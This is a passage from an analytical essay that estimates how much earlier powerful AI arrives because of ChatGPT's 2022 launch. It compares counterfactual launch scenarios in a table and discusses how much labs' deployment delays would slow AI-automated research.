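- The forecast covers a period in which AI does more and more of the research itself. In 2022 people did nearly all of it.

An example from Lifland shows how much the type of delay matters. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group predicts a median delay of about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second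 by three and a half to five months. A two-week wait for each new model therefore delays progress far more than a single six-week pause, because it slows the step in which one model helps to build the next. ChatGPT's launch probably affected investment and competition for longer than 15 weeks, and the estimate for one postponed training run doesn't include such effects.

### A plausible range

The formula for an early boom gives a rough range for each alternative history. It relies on guesses about how much longer the world would have waited for a launch with the same effect and how much the boom sped up capabilities progress. Nobody has measured that speedup. A 20% speedup is plausible if the leading companies already had most of the money they could use and better ideas drove most of the progress. A doubling is plausible if the tripling of chip sales in one year made a large difference.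 A larger speedup seems unlikely, since research rarely speeds up in proportion to its budget.

| What happens instead | Extra wait | Powerful AI arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches its chatbot with GPT-4 | 15 weeks | 2½ to 7½ weeks |
| OpenAI holds back and a rival launches first | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months |
| All companies limit access to their models | 3 to 4 years | 6 months to 2 years |

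The second row is the most useful for judging OpenAI's decision. In 2023, people guessed that Google was about six months from its own launch, or that it had an even chance of releasing a competitor by the end of the year. Anthropic had Claude, and DeepMind was considering a private trial of Sparrow for 2023. If the wait for another launch would have been nine months and the boom raised the pace of progress by half, ChatGPT brought powerful AI three months closer.

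Higher estimates usually cover more than the launch. One critic of OpenAI guessed in 2023 that the world would have needed another three to seven years to produce something like ChatGPT if the company had never built GPT-3 or invested in RLHF. That guess covers all of OpenAI's research, which the company could have done without selling access to anyone. Habryka, too, thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper two weeks before it announced the API, so rivals would have learned that larger models worked better even if no customer had used one.

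All three rows assume that the boom would have been equally strong whenever it began. If the early launch left the industry with more competitors and kept progress 5 percent faster, that would shorten a ten-year wait by almost six months, on top of the figures in the table. A later start would have delayed powerful AI by less than the table suggests if companies had then caught up quickly, using chips and methods that had accumulated in the meantime. Early public attention may also have made governments and companies more willing to slow down later. A year-long pause that happened only because people had been using chatbots since 2022 would more than offset any speedup estimated in the first two rows.
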